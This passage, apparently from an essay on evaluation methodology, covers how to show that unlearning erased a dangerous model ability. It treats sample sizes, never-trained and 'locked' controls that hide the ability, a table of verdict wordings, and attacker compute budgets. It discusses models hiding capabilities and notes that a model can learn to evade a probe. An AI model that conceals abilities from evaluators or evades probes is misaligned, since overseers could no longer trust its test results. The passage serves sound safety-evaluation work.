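The 1.645 is the number of standard errors that cuts off 5% at one end of a normal distribution, and 0.842 does the same for 20%, the permitted chance of missing a true erasure. A single right-or-wrong answer at 50% accuracy has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, and the 2 accounts for comparing two models. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, small margins require many questions. A margin of 1 point would take about 31,000.

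With 3,440 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.2 points. The fine-tuned model's observed lead can be at most 1.0 point, because the lead plus 1.645 standard errors must stay within the 3-point margin. The biology tests in *Deep Ignorance* had 868 and 1,076 questions, enough to detect the large effects the researchers were looking for, but too few to show that a lead is within 3 points, even if the two models scored the same.

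Giving both models the same questions won't do much to reduce the number needed here. It usually helps because a question that is hard for one model is hard for the other, but two models that are guessing get different questions right, so their errors don't cancel.

The fine-tuned model must stay within the margin on all four tests in the table. Requiring all four doesn't increase the chance of wrongly calling the ability erased, since a model with a real advantage on one test would still have to pass that test. But if a model that has truly lost the ability has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it would pass all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Raising that to 80% requires a 94.6% chance of passing each test, which takes about 5,870 questions per model. The model can then pass a test with an observed lead of up to 1.5 points.

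The questions also have to be independent. If 3,440 questions come from 20 tasks, and results within a task have a correlation of only 0.02, they give about as much precision as 780 independent questions. A program can easily prevent this by drawing new labels and a new rule for every prompt. Extra questions don't reduce the variation between training runs, so the laboratory should also repeat each retraining with several random seeds and report how much the results vary.

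### Wording for mixed results

Few real cases will be as clear as the invented one. Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to tie every term to a stated guarantee and a reference model. They cite the use of TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors that came with a retrained model for comparison, as an example of what happens otherwise. Several later papers used the questions without that model and counted wrong answers as forgetting. Without a never-trained control, a laboratory should not call an ability "erased".

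| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The tests find the ability in the known-hidden controls, and the fine-tuned model stays within the margin of both never-trained controls on every test | "Erased, within this budget and to within 3 points" |
| The same, but only the prompt tests worked on the known-hidden controls | "The tested prompts don't recover it" |
| The tests miss the ability in the known-hidden controls too | No verdict |
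| A fair prompt restores most of the lost gain, and the same search does nothing for the never-trained controls | "Hidden" |
| Prompts fail, but the fine-tuned model relearns faster than both never-trained controls | "Partly retained", with the difference in cost |
| The fine-tuned model beats one never-trained control and not the other | "Undetermined with these controls" |
| Only a probe finds a difference from the never-trained controls | "Internal traces remain, but nobody has shown that they still support the ability" |
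| The likely range for the advantage includes both zero and more than 3 points | "Too few questions to tell" |

People will most want to overstate the verdict "partly retained." As the small regression model showed, fast relearning may reflect only one surviving component. A laboratory that wants to claim more should find out how many prompts the fine-tuned model needed to recover. Recovery after ten prompts is much stronger evidence that the ability was hidden than recovery after 2,000 when the control needed 5,000.

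A model that does worse than the never-trained controls also falls within the margin. The laboratory has to run the unrelated-skill check described earlier, to rule out slow learning in general, before it uses the first row's wording.

Probe results deserve the least weight in either direction. Dingeto found that a model can learn to evade a probe, so the table has no row in which a probe's failure leads to "erased".

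### "Not recoverable within budget" is all it shows

One objection is that even the results in the first row don't establish erasure. They show only that one group didn't recover the ability with a certain number of prompts and a certain amount of training. Another group might recover it with ten times as much of both, which would mean the ability had been there all along.

A claim that an ability was erased should state the training budget used to test it. The adversarial training in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and a test of that size doesn't show whether the ability would stay lost against an attacker with a thousand processors. A laboratory deciding whether to publish a model's weights should base the budget on what such an attacker could afford.

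But the procedure gives stronger evidence than a failed recovery alone, because the same budget, or a small part of it, brought out the ability in models that were hiding it, and it helped the fine-tuned model no more than it helped models without the ability. The ability could still be hidden, but only more firmly than in any of the locked models, and in a way that gave no advantage in relearning. The lower bound on detection power gives some idea of how often that happens, provided the locks resemble what fine-tuning does, and nobody knows yet how closely they do. Publishing the models and the tests would let other people try larger budgets, and one genuine recovery would show that the ability had not been erased.

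Dropping the budget from the definition wouldn't improve the standard, because even the never-trained control would gain few-shot ability with enough training on ordinary text.
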